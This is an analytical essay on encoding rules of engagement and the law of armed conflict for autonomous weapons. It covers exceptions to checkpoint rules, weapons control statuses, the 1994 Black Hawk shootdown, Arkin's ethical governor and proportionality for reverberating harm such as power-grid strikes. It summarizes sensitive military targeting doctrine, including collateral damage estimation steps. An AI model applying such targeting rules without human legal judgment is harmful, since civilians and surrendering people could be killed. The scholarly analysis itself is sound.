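A rule for using force is structured much like McCarthy's rule about boats. It states conditions, and anyone who knows the subject can think of cases that meet them but should be exceptions. Most rules of engagement in current use are secret, but *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) prints ten sample rules for guarding a checkpoint. They are meant for a language model rather than for soldiers, but they are short and specific enough to test.

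### A rule for a checkpoint

The first of the ten rules forbids lethal or violent force "unless hostile intent is confirmed by sensor evidence." In the notation used for the radar strike, this becomes:

permitted(force) only if intent-confirmed

This version cannot wrongly permit anything, because it states only what force requires. But a weapon whose rules were all of this kind would never have permission to fire. At some point the designer has to write "if":

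permitted(force) if intent-confirmed

Suppose a man gets out of a car and shoots at the checkpoint. A camera records it, which confirms his hostile intent. The guards shoot back, and he falls, drops his gun and lies still. The rule still permits force against him, but the law does not. As *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* explains, Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks on people who clearly express an intention to surrender or whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves. These exceptions have exceptions of their own:

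| Why the rule seems to permit force | What rules it out | What would permit it again |
|---|---|---|
| A man has shot at the checkpoint | He has put down his gun and raised his hands | He picks the gun up again |
| A man has shot at the checkpoint | He is too badly wounded to defend himself | He recovers enough to go on shooting |
| A truck belongs to the enemy's army | It is an ambulance carrying the wounded | Its crew uses it to launch attacks |
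| A camera shows someone holding a rifle | The "rifle" is a mop | The person turns out to have a real gun as well |

The mop is a different problem from the others. A cleaner with a mop is not an exception to a rule that the weapon may fire at armed attackers, because the cleaner was never an armed attacker. But a program can test only what its sensors report, so the rule it actually applies is "fire if the camera reports an armed attacker", and every way the camera can be wrong is an exception to that rule.

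Some of the other checkpoint rules help. One requires current sensor data to justify any harmful action, and another limits the system to observing and reporting if it suspects noncombatants are present. A lawyer would see that a helpless attacker now counts as a noncombatant, but a designer would have to write that into the program.

The list of ten rules also leaves out self-defense, an exception that would allow more force. Yet the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) describes the right of self-defense as inherent in all rules of engagement.

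### Two readings of "unless"

The word "unless" is ambiguous even when a rule has no missing exceptions. Logicians often read "A unless B" as "A or B, or both". On this reading, "no force unless intent is confirmed" leaves open whether force is allowed once intent is confirmed, whereas in everyday speech people tend to assume that it is.

The two readings can lead to different decisions at the checkpoint. Suppose the attacker is still shooting and a bystander is crouching beside him. On the logician's reading, the first rule gives no permission, so the rule about noncombatants limits the system to observing and reporting. On the everyday reading, the first rule permits force and the noncombatant rule forbids it. The first rule has the priority "critical" and the noncombatant rule only "high", so a program that follows priorities would shoot.

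*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) deals with this ambiguity in rules for a care robot. The robot should open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed. The paper replaces "unless" with an explicit if-then-else structure, which for this example could look like this:

1. If the user is highly distressed, open the curtains.
2. Otherwise, if the user is undressed, leave them closed and explain why.
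3. Otherwise, open them.

The order of the exceptions is now clear. But the last line applies to every situation nobody thought of, including one where the curtain rail is about to fall on the user. Designers who write a weapon's rules in this form have to decide whether the last line is "fire" or "hold fire".

### Hart on exceptions and open texture

Lawyers had noticed open-ended exceptions before computer scientists did. In a 1949 essay, *The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights*, the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote that to understand contracts, a student must learn both the usual conditions, such as an offer and an acceptance, and what can defeat a contract that meets them, such as fraud or threats. He thought nobody could explain such a concept without the word "unless", and called it "defeasible". Hart later gave up the essay's broader theory of action, but the term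 stayed in use, first in law and philosophy and then in logic.

Hart returned to the subject in *The Concept of Law* (1961) with the example of a promise to visit a friend, which a person should break if someone else is dangerously ill and needs them. Nobody can list all such excuses in advance, but Hart argues that a rule ending in "unless" is still a rule, because usually no excuse applies and the promise must be kept. McCarthy's defense of "unless something prevents it" is similar.

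Courts handle defeasible concepts with a default, so that once someone shows that the usual conditions for a contract hold, the contract stands unless the other side raises a defense. This works fairly well because the other side has a strong interest in finding a defense, and usually has a lawyer and a few weeks to look for one. Nobody argues on behalf of a person seen through a missile's camera, so the designer or operator has to think of the possible reasons not to attack that person beforehand.

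Hart also discussed the "open texture" of legal language. For example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor. Hart argued that lawmakers can't avoid such cases because they don't know every combination of facts that will arise and haven't decided what they want in the cases they never imagined.

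The rule "no strike while a civilian is within the radius" has the same weakness. Suppose a civilian contractor is repairing the radar. The commander who wrote the rule may have been thinking of farmers and children, and may have no settled view on contractors. But a state has to give every fluent a value, so the designer must make "civilian" either true or false of the contractor. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a chapter on the relatively indeterminate parts of targeting law, argues that AI will push this law toward more mechanical and objective tests. Whoever chooses those tests will also be deciding cases that the law had left to judgment.

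### Where the comparison with physical obstacles fails

No list of preconditions or permissions that someone can check beforehand covers every case, but a missing precondition can show up as a failed prediction. If the designer forgot about birds and one hits the missile, the radar survives. The aircraft can detect that its prediction was wrong, and a program like Thielscher's can look for an explanation. If the designer forgot about surrender, though, the missile works as predicted and kills people who had their hands up. The program has no failed prediction to explain, so it will do the same next time, and someone outside the program has to notice the mistake.

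The sensible default is different too. It is reasonable to assume that a boat is sound because most boats are. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian whenever there is doubt whether that person is one. This requirement doesn't depend on how common civilians are, so it protects someone in a crowd made up mostly of fighters as well as someone on an ordinary street.

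Enemies also create exceptions on purpose. They can physically obstruct the weapon by jamming a sensor, but they can also pretend to surrender so that it holds its fire, or fight in civilian clothes so that it can't tell whom it may attack. An enemy who discovers a missing exception can use it to make the weapon kill people it should have spared. In *Cutting the Cord*, a paper for the US Air War College, Trsek (2014) expects enemies to try to magnify errors of identification whenever this serves their military or political purposes. A designer who studies past missions will therefore underestimate how often an exception will matter once the enemy knows about it.

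### Hold, tight and free

Air defense units have long had orders for what to do when they don't know what they are looking at. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01* (2020), its manual for air and missile defense, lists weapons control status among the procedures that units agree on in advance, alongside the rules of engagement and published criteria for identifying aircraft. There are three statuses, which The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, an opinion article, defines in line with standard military usage:

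- **Hold:** fire only in self-defense or on a specific order.
- **Tight:** fire only at targets positively identified as hostile.
- **Free:** fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.

These statuses set different defaults. A unit that knows nothing about an aircraft must leave it alone under "tight" but may shoot at it under "free". "Free" most resembles the assumption that a boat will work unless something prevents it.

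For example, an aircraft appears on a battery's radar, 40 kilometers away and approaching. The battery sends it an electronic query, to which friendly aircraft should reply with a code, and gets no answer. The aircraft could be an enemy bomber, a friendly fighter with a broken transponder or an airliner. What the battery may do depends on its status and on what it learns next:

| What the battery learns next | Hold | Tight | Free |
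|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Don't fire | Don't fire | May fire |
| The aircraft sends the correct friendly code | Don't fire | Don't fire | Don't fire |
| Its radar signals identify it as an enemy bomber | Wait for an order | May fire | May fire |
| It attacks the battery | May fire in self-defense | May fire | May fire |
| It is an airliner from a neutral country | Don't fire | Don't fire | The status alone doesn't forbid firing |

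A status isn't a complete rule. The airliner is neither hostile nor friendly, and someone who read "free" literally could shoot it down. The law of armed conflict forbids this, so the battery has to apply the law as well as its status.

"Tight" has gaps too. An enemy bomber can signal surrender by waggling its wings, but it is still positively identified as hostile. "Positively identified" also depends on unstated conditions, because someone has to decide what evidence is enough.

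Weapons control statuses matter most when there is no time to ask for approval. According to the U.S. Army manual, engagements with rockets and small drones can't wait for the usual chain of authorities to approve them. The lowest level of command uses the rules of engagement, fire control orders and weapons control status to decide whether to engage. An autonomous weapon that has lost contact with its operator similarly can't ask for approval.

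The American Mind proposes applying the same three statuses to autonomous weapons, with the commander choosing one to suit the surroundings. This would make clear who had accepted the risk of a mistake, and whether the risk was of wrongly firing or wrongly holding fire. The chosen status would not help the weapon identify anything. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would still look like any other unidentified aircraft, so the weapon would spare it under "tight" and could shoot it down under "free".

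### The Black Hawks over northern Iraq

In April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had mistaken them for Hinds, Soviet-made helicopters that Iraq used. Trsek reconstructs the decision from the official report. The report doesn't print the rules of engagement, but Trsek infers that the pilots needed at least four conditions before firing:

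| Condition | What the pilots had to go on | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft are not friendly | Wrong codes, one correct reply, then failed queries | They were American |
| The aircraft are hostile | A close pass, in which they looked like Hinds | They were Black Hawks with external fuel tanks |
| They are inside the no-fly zone | Their position | They were inside it |
| The line of fire is clear | The pilots' own maneuvering | It was clear |

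The most secure query got a correct reply, which Trsek says would have made most pilots hesitate, but neither fighter could get it again. The helicopters were also using the wrong code for the area in another mode. During the close pass, the lead pilot mistook the helicopters' fuel tanks for the weapons that a Hind carries on its sides.

The crew of a radar plane overhead knew the helicopters were in the area but didn't tell the F-15 pilots, and never labeled the radar contacts as friendly or hostile. To the pilots, a friendly flight that nobody had mentioned looked the same as no friendly flight. The pilots also failed to contact the airborne commander, which Trsek thinks the rules required.

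A longer list of conditions would not have saved the helicopters, because the pilots applied the main conditions to false information. Trsek thinks an autonomous aircraft might have done better, because it would have had sharper optics, a library of images and a minimum confidence level for firing, and would not have skipped a step. The last advantage is the most convincing, since a program reliably carries out the steps on its list. The confidence threshold is less reassuring. Trsek concedes that a machine would also have had to distinguish the fuel tanks from the weapons they resembled. If its library had no pictures of Black Hawks with external tanks, it might have identified the helicopters as Hinds with high confidence.

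Trsek also discusses Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down in July 1988, killing 290 people. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its captain had less than four minutes to decide whether the approaching aircraft was an F-14 fighter. The airliner had sent both a military and a civilian code. Some of the crew reported that it was descending, although the ship's system recorded a steady climb. Trsek argues that a machine might have given more weight to the recorded climb and the absence of targeting radar, and would have held its fire if it could not meet the required confidence level.

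But that depends on the default. After an earlier attack on another American ship, the navy had told commanders that they didn't have to be shot at before responding. A drone can wait, because nobody dies if it waits too long and the enemy destroys it. But if a machine defending a ship with several hundred people aboard does nothing whenever it is uncertain, it puts them at risk.

### Writing the exceptions in defeasible logic

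Defeasible deontic logic is a formal language for rules with exceptions, designed for legal reasoning. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) uses it to encode laws for robots. A theory in this language consists of facts, rules and a ranking of conflicting rules. Strict rules have no exceptions, while a defeasible rule is overridden when a higher-ranked rule contradicts it.

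The rule about surrender could look like this, where ⇒ marks a defeasible rule and > means "outranks":

- r1: enemy soldier ⇒ attack permitted
- r2: surrendering ⇒ attack forbidden
- r3: surrendering, hostile act ⇒ attack permitted
- r2 > r1 and r3 > r2

If the program's only information is that a person is an enemy soldier, r1 permits an attack. If it then receives information that the soldier is surrendering, r2 outranks r1 and forbids the attack. If the soldier then throws a grenade, r3 permits the attack again. As with circumscription, a new fact can reverse the conclusion without producing a contradiction.

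*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes another useful device, the "defeater", which blocks a conclusion without proving anything else. Doubt about whether someone is a soldier could work this way, removing the permission to attack without making the program conclude that the person is a civilian.

The rules above omit a protection in Additional Protocol I, which also forbids attacks on people parachuting from an aircraft in distress, though not on airborne troops. If a designer forgot this protection, r1 would permit an attack on a pilot who had just bailed out, because correctly applying the exceptions in the theory does not reveal the missing ones.

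Published encodings cover only parts of the problem. *A model to coordinate UAVs in urban environments using defeasible logic* (2009) covers how unmanned aircraft avoid buildings and one another, but not the use of force. *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) does cover the use of force, but its model is semi-formal and does not use defeasible logic. The model follows the steps NATO commanders use to choose targets and weapons, and has a separate module for each legal test, so a commander could delegate one test to the machine and carry out the others in person.

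Zurek and colleagues think a working system would need both explicit rules and methods that learn from data. They want the legal tests to be explicit so that people can examine a decision afterward, but accept that less transparent methods may have to supply some of the inputs. They expect that software will soon be able to tell military from civilian aircraft, but consider it much harder to recognize when a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting. The difficult exceptions are therefore handled in the inputs to the legal tests, where the explicit rules can't correct mistakes.

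*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes turning rules of engagement and mission plans into clauses that software can execute after a legal officer has reviewed them. For some kinds of engagement, force would need separate approval from the software of several designated officers, so that one compromised component could not authorize it. The paper leaves lethal autonomous weapons to later work. In *Navigating the Minefield*, a paper for the US Army War College, Bell (2025) calls for "digitally encoded rules of engagement" in semi-autonomous drones. The proposal requires the rules to be clear and restrictive, but someone would still have to find the exceptions.

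### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known design for applying such rules inside a weapon is Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", from his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. Arkin's case for it is that soldiers sometimes commit crimes out of fear, anger or a desire for revenge, and that a robot without these emotions might follow the law more consistently. The governor is a piece of software between the robot's decision to fire and its weapon. As Klincewicz describes it, it works roughly as follows:

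1. The robot's other software proposes using lethal force, and the command goes to the governor.
2. Other parts of the system supply evidence about the target, nearby civilians and the likely damage.
3. The governor applies the constraints that come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement.
4. If the evidence meets every condition in a long if-then statement, the robot may fire.
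5. A constraint, such as a limit on expected casualties, can stop the process at any point.

In one of Arkin's examples, an unmanned aircraft finds an enemy convoy inside an area where it may attack. A hospital lies a short distance to the west, an apartment building to the north and a lone taxi to the south. The governor determines that the mission requires attacks on enemy convoys, and assesses whether attacking this one is permissible in these surroundings.

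Klincewicz objects that the example assumes the hardest part is already done. The aircraft has "discriminated" the convoy and "identified" the taxi, so it already has a correct description of the scene. The governor then "assesses" the situation, which it can do only if it has already picked out the facts that bear on the possible deaths. Deciding which facts are relevant is the broad frame problem, and the governor does not solve it.

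In the convoy example, Arkin included the hospital, the apartments and the taxi because he knew they mattered. Suppose the last truck in the convoy is carrying prisoners the enemy has captured. If nobody has written a constraint about prisoners or given the aircraft a way to detect them, every condition in the if-then statement can still hold.

Klincewicz argues that a robot whose governor uses simple if-then rules needs more than better vision, because judging military necessity, or telling a fighter from a civilian, means searching a very large range of possibilities that nobody has fully specified. He notes that Arkin himself didn't expect machines to have these abilities soon. Better cameras would help with the taxi, but they wouldn't give the program the information that prisoners matter.

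An autonomous weapon needs to judge relevance correctly only in the situations it meets. For a minefield of drifting torpedoes or a stretch of empty ocean, people can make most of those judgments beforehand. Klincewicz's conclusion that no autonomous weapon can act ethically until its designers have at least approximately solved the frame problem is therefore too strong, although the objection is much stronger for a weapon used in a town.

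Klincewicz's main worry, though, is what would happen if designers succeeded. Software that could sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones in battle would be enormously complex. Complex software has more bugs, which attackers use to take control of machines. He thinks the harm from a hijacked weapon would outweigh the benefit of one that never disobeys. Requiring several independent approvals, as *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes, would make a hijacking harder, but only if the attacker could not use the same bug to obtain them all.

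Engineers could also cut the weapon off from all communication. Klincewicz accepts that this would make it very hard to hijack, but says it would restrict the weapon to fairly predictable places, such as open desert or water. It would also stop anyone from telling the weapon about an exception that came up after launch, such as the second aid convoy on its way to the radar truck.

### Schieman's unmarked medical vehicle

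*LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022) makes a different objection to Arkin. Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy, argues that people don't realize how much harder it is to follow the law than it seems, because they do it without noticing how.

The law is hard to program partly because it mixes several kinds of rule. Some are like computer commands, with an exact condition and an exact action. Others give permission, like the castling rule in chess, which a player doesn't break by never castling. Still others are as abstract as "treat people with respect", and people have to work out more specific rules from them. A program can't represent "stay inside the marked area" and "you may fire in self-defense" in the same way, and "spare civilians where possible" fits neither pattern.

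It can also be difficult to say what the words of a rule mean. Additional Protocol I requires armed forces at sea and in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. How strict this is depends almost entirely on the word "reasonable", which people learn to use from the habits of a community. Schieman gives the everyday example of telling his son not to hit people. He means something like "unless they are hurting you", but he finds it hard to state exactly when hitting someone would be justified.

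The last difficulty is that people have to reconcile rules with one another. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". In its 1956 manual, the US Army interprets this as a ban on assassination and on offering a reward for an enemy "dead or alive", a reading nobody could work out from the rule's wording alone.

Schieman's best example combines all three difficulties. The First Geneva Convention establishes the red cross and red crescent as signs that protect medical staff and vehicles. In some counterinsurgency campaigns, the rules of engagement let soldiers fire on unmarked civilian vehicles even when these seemed to be used to give wounded people life-saving care. The rules allowed this because fighters often used unmarked vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence after a battle. An unmarked vehicle may still be doing the medical work that the signs exist to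 protect.

A designer could make the exception depend on the red cross, which a camera can detect, but the program would then fire on unmarked ambulances. If the exception depends on whether the vehicle is carrying wounded people, the program must detect what is inside, and the enemy can protect a load of rifles by putting a wounded man on top of it. Schieman treats these rules of engagement as legally justifiable, but the second version is arguably closer to the law. A later protocol to the Geneva Conventions bases protection on the legal status of a person or object, not on the emblem. A person must decide how much risk to accept on each side before any ranking of rules can settle the choice.

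### Whether a weapon has to understand its rules

One reply to Klincewicz and Schieman is that soldiers also work from unfinished rules. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that the law judges people by the information reasonably available to them at the time. A pilot strafing a trench can hardly tell which soldiers are too badly wounded to fight, but this doesn't make aircraft illegal. Soldiers in a civil war often can't tell fighters from civilians, so they have to hold their fire until someone takes a direct part in the fighting.

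This reply defeats any demand that a machine should never make a mistake. It also weakens the argument of *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), which constructs variations on the trolley problem in which a device provably can't meet its standards. In the simplest one, the device has contradictory goals, and a soldier with contradictory orders would be no better off. But soldiers can sometimes sense an exception that a rule leaves out, which the programs described so far do not. For example, a guard who has never heard of the rule about parachutes may still feel that there is something wrong with shooting a man hanging helplessly from one.

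Another reply is that a weapon has to comply with the law but doesn't have to understand it. Liivoja, Massingham and colleagues stress that legal duties belong to people and states, not to the weapon. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* takes the same view and gives the example of an enemy command center with up to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone. An armed drone that recognizes uniforms and guns would kill the soldiers and perhaps three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephones for pistols. The article argues that if the bomb is lawful, so is the drone, and that the attacker may even be obliged to use the drone.

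Schieman has some sympathy with this reply, because everyone might be better off if machines complied with the law more often than soldiers do. But he thinks a machine with no explicit rules, trained only on examples of lawful attacks, would at best learn something close to the law. It might learn that civilians are usually not targets, when the rule is that nobody may ever target them deliberately. Such a machine might behave well in familiar cases but badly in new ones.

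The reply about compliance is right about who has the legal duties, but it requires the person who sends the drone to have the understanding that the drone lacks. That person can allow for the drone confusing mops and telephones with guns, because tests have shown how often this happens. If nobody has tested the drone on people who are surrendering, the person has no error rate to use in the decision and has to recognize this before launch.

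## Indirect harm from an attack and how far it must be foreseen

A missile can hit the right truck and still kill people several kilometers away. If the explosion brings down a power line, a water-treatment plant may stop working, and people who drink the untreated water may fall ill weeks later. Attackers must by law consider civilian harm before they fire, so they face a version of the ramification problem in working out what else will change if the weapon works as intended.

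### Proportionality and precautions

The rule of proportionality in Article 51 of Additional Protocol I forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated." The rule concerns incidental harm, meaning harm to civilians from an attack on a lawful target, and it allows some of this harm even when the attacker knows it will happen.

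Article 57 requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful and that the harm won't be excessive, and to choose weapons and tactics that keep the harm as low as possible. If it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack. For example, a pilot who was right to take off may have to turn back if a school bus stops beside the radar truck.

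How much an attacker has to verify depends on the situation, but the ban on excessive harm applies in every case. Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, explains that an attacker with weeks to plan can reasonably gather far more information than one with minutes. An attacker who has better information than the law requires must still use it.

The duty to cancel is difficult for an autonomous weapon because it depends on someone noticing that circumstances have changed. An aircraft may be able to detect a bus, but it can't detect that a village's only other water pump broke down an hour ago. The people who know about the pump may have no way to contact the aircraft or its operator.

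### How planners estimate collateral damage

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a publicly released instruction, describes the American method. Its tables give a radius for each weapon that allows for the weapon's inaccuracy and the reach of its blast and fragments. An analyst looks for civilians and protected objects within that radius of the target.

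The analysis has up to five levels. At the first, the analyst uses a single radius large enough for almost every non-nuclear weapon in the American inventory. At the next levels, the analyst shrinks the area by specifying the type of weapon and then how to use it, for example by setting the fuze so that the warhead explodes underground. If at any level the area contains no civilians or protected objects, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can stop. If some remain after the fourth level, the analyst estimates how many people the attack will kill or injure. When this number exceeds a limit in the rules of engagement, the strike needs a special review.

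At the first three levels, the method allows a risk of just under 10 percent that someone standing outside the area, unprotected and in the open, will be seriously wounded.

The method covers some indirect effects. Analysts can use computer models of floods, fires and toxic clouds to redraw the area, and they treat power lines that carry civilian electricity as protected objects, whatever their size. But it leaves out several things that could matter in the strike on the radar:

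| What the method leaves out | Example | How a logician would describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon malfunctions | A fin breaks and the missile lands in a village | A qualification, which the method assumes away by default |
| Passers-by whom nobody could predict | A cyclist rides past the truck | A missing fact about the current state |
| Secondary explosions | Ammunition in the truck blows up | A ramification with no reliable rule to derive it |

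The Joint Chiefs say they omit secondary explosions because nobody can consistently measure or predict them. They ask commanders to keep the extra risk in mind.

An analyst can use a blast radius to see that a power line may come down. To find out who depends on the line, the analyst also needs a map of the electricity network and some knowledge of the buildings connected to it. Just Security's *The Principle of Proportionality in the DoD Law of War Manual* reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), some states and other commentators argue that commanders should model these knock-on effects as well as the explosion.

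An estimate also does not determine whether an attack is lawful. The Joint Chiefs call estimates "perishable" and warn that the method should not be the only reason for delaying fire on a lawful target. France's joint doctrine center, CICDE (2014), similarly presents its method as an aid to decisions rather than a restriction on them.

### The dispute over reverberating harm

Lawyers call harm that follows from an attack through a series of steps "reverberating". The usual example is an attack on a power station that stops water purification and spreads disease. Robert Kolb, a professor of international law, writes in *Indirect or Reverberating Excessive Collateral Damage in Modern IHL* (Lieber Institute, 2025) that for many years lawyers applied the proportionality rule only to harm around the point of impact. More recently, legal writers and militaries have increasingly expected commanders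 to consider harm farther away.

Gillard sets no limit on distance, time or the number of steps. The treaty requires the military advantage to be "direct", but it has no such requirement for the harm. Instead, Gillard applies two tests:

1. **Causation:** the harm would not happen without the attack. Harm that comes from someone else's conduct, and not from the attack's physical effects, does not count.
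2. **Foreseeability:** a reasonable person in the attacker's place would have foreseen the harm, given the information that was available or that the attacker should have obtained.

Suppose an attack damages a water plant in a country that can't import spare parts because of sanctions. The resulting deaths count as harm from the attack because they follow from the physical damage, even though another government imposed the sanctions. If the enemy executes prisoners in revenge for the attack, those deaths don't count, however predictable they were.

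The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* sets a narrower limit. As Just Security explains, it generally restricts the assessment to foreseeable "immediate or direct harms" and lets commanders ignore "remote" ones. The legal scholar Yoram Dinstein also excludes effects that are too remote. Experts drafting a manual on air and missile warfare couldn't agree on whether, or how far, reverberating effects count.

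One argument for a closer limit is that responsibility has to end somewhere, and commanders can't trace every consequence of an explosion. Kolb gives the example of a 2022 Russian attack on a satellite network that Ukraine's army used, which cut off the internet for about 9,000 subscribers in France for two weeks. Kolb doubts that commanders are normally equipped to predict such effects. Gillard objects to a separate test of remoteness because its supporters don't explain what "remote" means. Foreseeability already excludes consequences that nobody could reasonably have predicted, so a remoteness test makes a difference only when the attacker could have foreseen the harm.

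The two sides are closer than their wording suggests. The American manual requires commanders to count the deaths they expect in a hospital soon after a strike on the power plant that supplies it, even though several steps separate the strike from those deaths. The manual's examples of remote harm include job losses when a factory is destroyed, but Just Security points out that these wouldn't count on any view, because they aren't death, injury or damage to an object. The remaining disagreement is mostly about physical harm that is foreseeable but slow, such as an epidemic. Just Security proposes rewording the manual to cover all "direct or indirect harms reasonably foreseeable" from an attack.

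Lawyers who accept that reverberating harm counts can still disagree about unlikely harm. In one of Kolb's cases, a bomb might damage a laboratory and release dangerous viruses. The commander chooses a weapon and fuze that make this very unlikely, and Kolb concludes that an epidemic is then no longer legally "expected". Gillard thinks a low probability reduces the weight of a foreseeable harm but doesn't remove it from the assessment. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance of an epidemic that would kill 5,000 people, multiplying the two would give it the weight of five deaths. Gillard doesn't prescribe that formula, but the example shows how much can depend on whether a planner gives a small risk less weight or ignores it.

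In March 2026, *Trump's Strait Threat and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) considered possible American strikes on Iran's power plants. It found a strike arguably lawful if the particular plant supplied military radar or missile batteries, but warned that large-scale attacks on the grid could foreseeably disrupt hospitals, water pumping and sewage treatment. *There may be legal basis for striking parts of Iran's electrical grid* (2026) was more favorable to such strikes, arguing that they could weaken Iran's ability to attack the United States and its allies, but agreed that each strike must pass the proportionality test.

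### Iraq's electricity system in 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft attacked Iraq's power system and reduced its capacity to 15 percent of the prewar level. Hospitals could treat fewer patients, health workers couldn't keep enough vaccine cold, and cities couldn't treat their sewage. Kolb, who draws on an article by Robinson and Nohle, reports an estimate of about 70,000 civilian deaths from these attacks.

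This number is a very uncertain estimate, not a count of individual deaths. The effects of the power cuts are hard to separate from those of international sanctions, the coalition's bombing of other targets, and the uprisings that followed the war. Under Gillard's test, sanctions that delayed repairs would not excuse the attackers, but deaths that would have happened even with the power on should not count against them.

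Kolb thinks the long-term effects may not have been foreseeable at the time, because militaries weren't sufficiently aware of them. This argument is more convincing for the scale of the harm than for the chain of events that led to it. The planners in 1991 could have learned from any engineer that water pumps need electricity, but predicting how many people would die would have been much harder.

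Just Security recounts that by 1999, the attacks on Baghdad's power supply had led the Pentagon's lawyers to give advice about attacking infrastructure with both military and civilian uses. They said a commander can't properly weigh such an attack without first making a reasonable effort to find out whether public health depends on the infrastructure. Kolb now considers the effects of these attacks on public health common military knowledge. The Center for Civilians in Conflict argues that the evidence has made it very hard to call those effects unforeseeable.

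### A clinic on the radar's power line

Suppose the radar's crew has parked it beside a village power line and connected it to the line to save fuel. The line also supplies a clinic two kilometers away and the pump at the village's water-treatment plant. The clinic's generator has enough fuel for eight hours. The aircraft's missile destroys the radar, and fragments cut the line.

The following table shows what could happen next and which harm each legal position would probably include, assuming the attacker could have obtained the facts in the second column.

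| Harm | Facts someone must supply | Only harm near the impact | US manual | Gillard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The power line is damaged | The line is within reach of the fragments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two patients on breathing machines die that night | The line feeds the clinic, the generator has eight hours of fuel, and nobody can move the patients | No | Yes | Yes |
| Twelve villagers die of disease over the next month | The line feeds the pump, and there is no other clean water | No | Probably not | Yes |
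| Enemy soldiers shoot three villagers in revenge | The soldiers have done this before | No | Probably not | No |

Schmitt (2026) writes in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that civilian infrastructure becomes a military objective only when it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. A line that powers a military radar might meet this test, but the attacker would still have to consider harm to the patients and the villagers.

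To derive the first part of the chain, a program could use the kind of causal relationships that turned on the lamp in Thielscher's circuit:

- ¬line causes ¬clinic-mains
- ¬clinic-mains causes ¬clinic-power if ¬generator-fuel
- ¬line causes ¬pump

Each rule is short, but different people have the necessary knowledge. The electricity company knows where the line goes, the clinic's staff know how much fuel they have, and a health official may know how quickly disease spreads when the pump stops. The line's route might stay the same for years, but the fuel level changes every day.

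If nobody supplies the first rule, the program will conclude by the law of persistence that the clinic still has mains power after the strike. It will not report that it lacks information about the clinic, and its prediction will look the same as it would for a clinic on a different line.

Designers can call a program that handles ramifications correct if it derives the consequences of the facts it has without error. The law requires more of an attacker, who must also make a reasonable effort to find the facts. The Pentagon lawyers' advice from 1999 amounts to a warning against assuming that no civilians depend on a power system merely because nobody has looked.

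This effort is harder because the order to the aircraft does not specify a particular truck. The radar could be in an empty field or beside the clinic's line, and an attack in each place would have a different chain of effects. The commander must therefore investigate every place in the marked area where the aircraft might fire, or give the aircraft enough information to compute the consequences itself.

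### Foreseeability and the next chance to act

Legally, indirect effects count only if a reasonable attacker would foresee them. Thielscher ends a single step in a formal model at the next chance for someone to act. Nobody can act between the line breaking and the clinic losing mains power, so both belong in the same step as the strike. The staff then have eight hours to find fuel or move their patients, so the deaths are delayed effects.

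If the aircraft's planner predicts only the state right after the strike, the prediction will show a clinic running on its generator, with all its patients alive. To predict the deaths, the planner must project at least eight hours ahead, by which time the aircraft will have landed.

An attacker's legal responsibility for harm doesn't end just because other people have a chance to prevent it. Gillard allows an attacker to take likely repairs into account, but warns that war is usually too unpredictable to give them much weight. Gillard would give expected help from aid agencies almost no weight, finding something perverse in using it to justify more harm. Kolb is more lenient about repairs. In one of Kolb's cases, a commander expects engineers to repair slight damage to a power station quickly, but an exceptional shortage of spare parts prevents this. Kolb concludes that the additional harm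 was not foreseeable. The difference matters for the clinic because a planner who assumes the line will be working again within eight hours will predict no deaths there.

Someone's opportunity to act can also matter in law even when it makes no difference in the model. The enemy soldiers' revenge may be a perfectly predictable consequence of the strike, and a planner with a rule for it would include it. Gillard's test excludes it because it results from the soldiers' conduct and not from the explosion. A designer who wants the program to follow this test must therefore record both what causes each effect and whose conduct it depends on.

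Foreseeability also changes as people learn more. In 1991, an attacker could plausibly have claimed not to know what indirect harm an attack on a power grid would cause. That claim would be much harder to make today, although pumps and power lines work the same way. A program's causal rules can therefore be adequate when its designers write them and later fall short of the legal standard, even if no new error has been introduced.

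The time available also matters, and militaries can shorten it by their own choices. In the foreword to *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), Jan Egeland of the Norwegian Refugee Council warns that AI systems can generate possible targets faster than people can validate them. A commander under fire may have no time to ask where a power line goes. Having too many software-generated targets to check is a much weaker excuse, at least when the operation could have waited.

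### A strike that changes the rules for the next one

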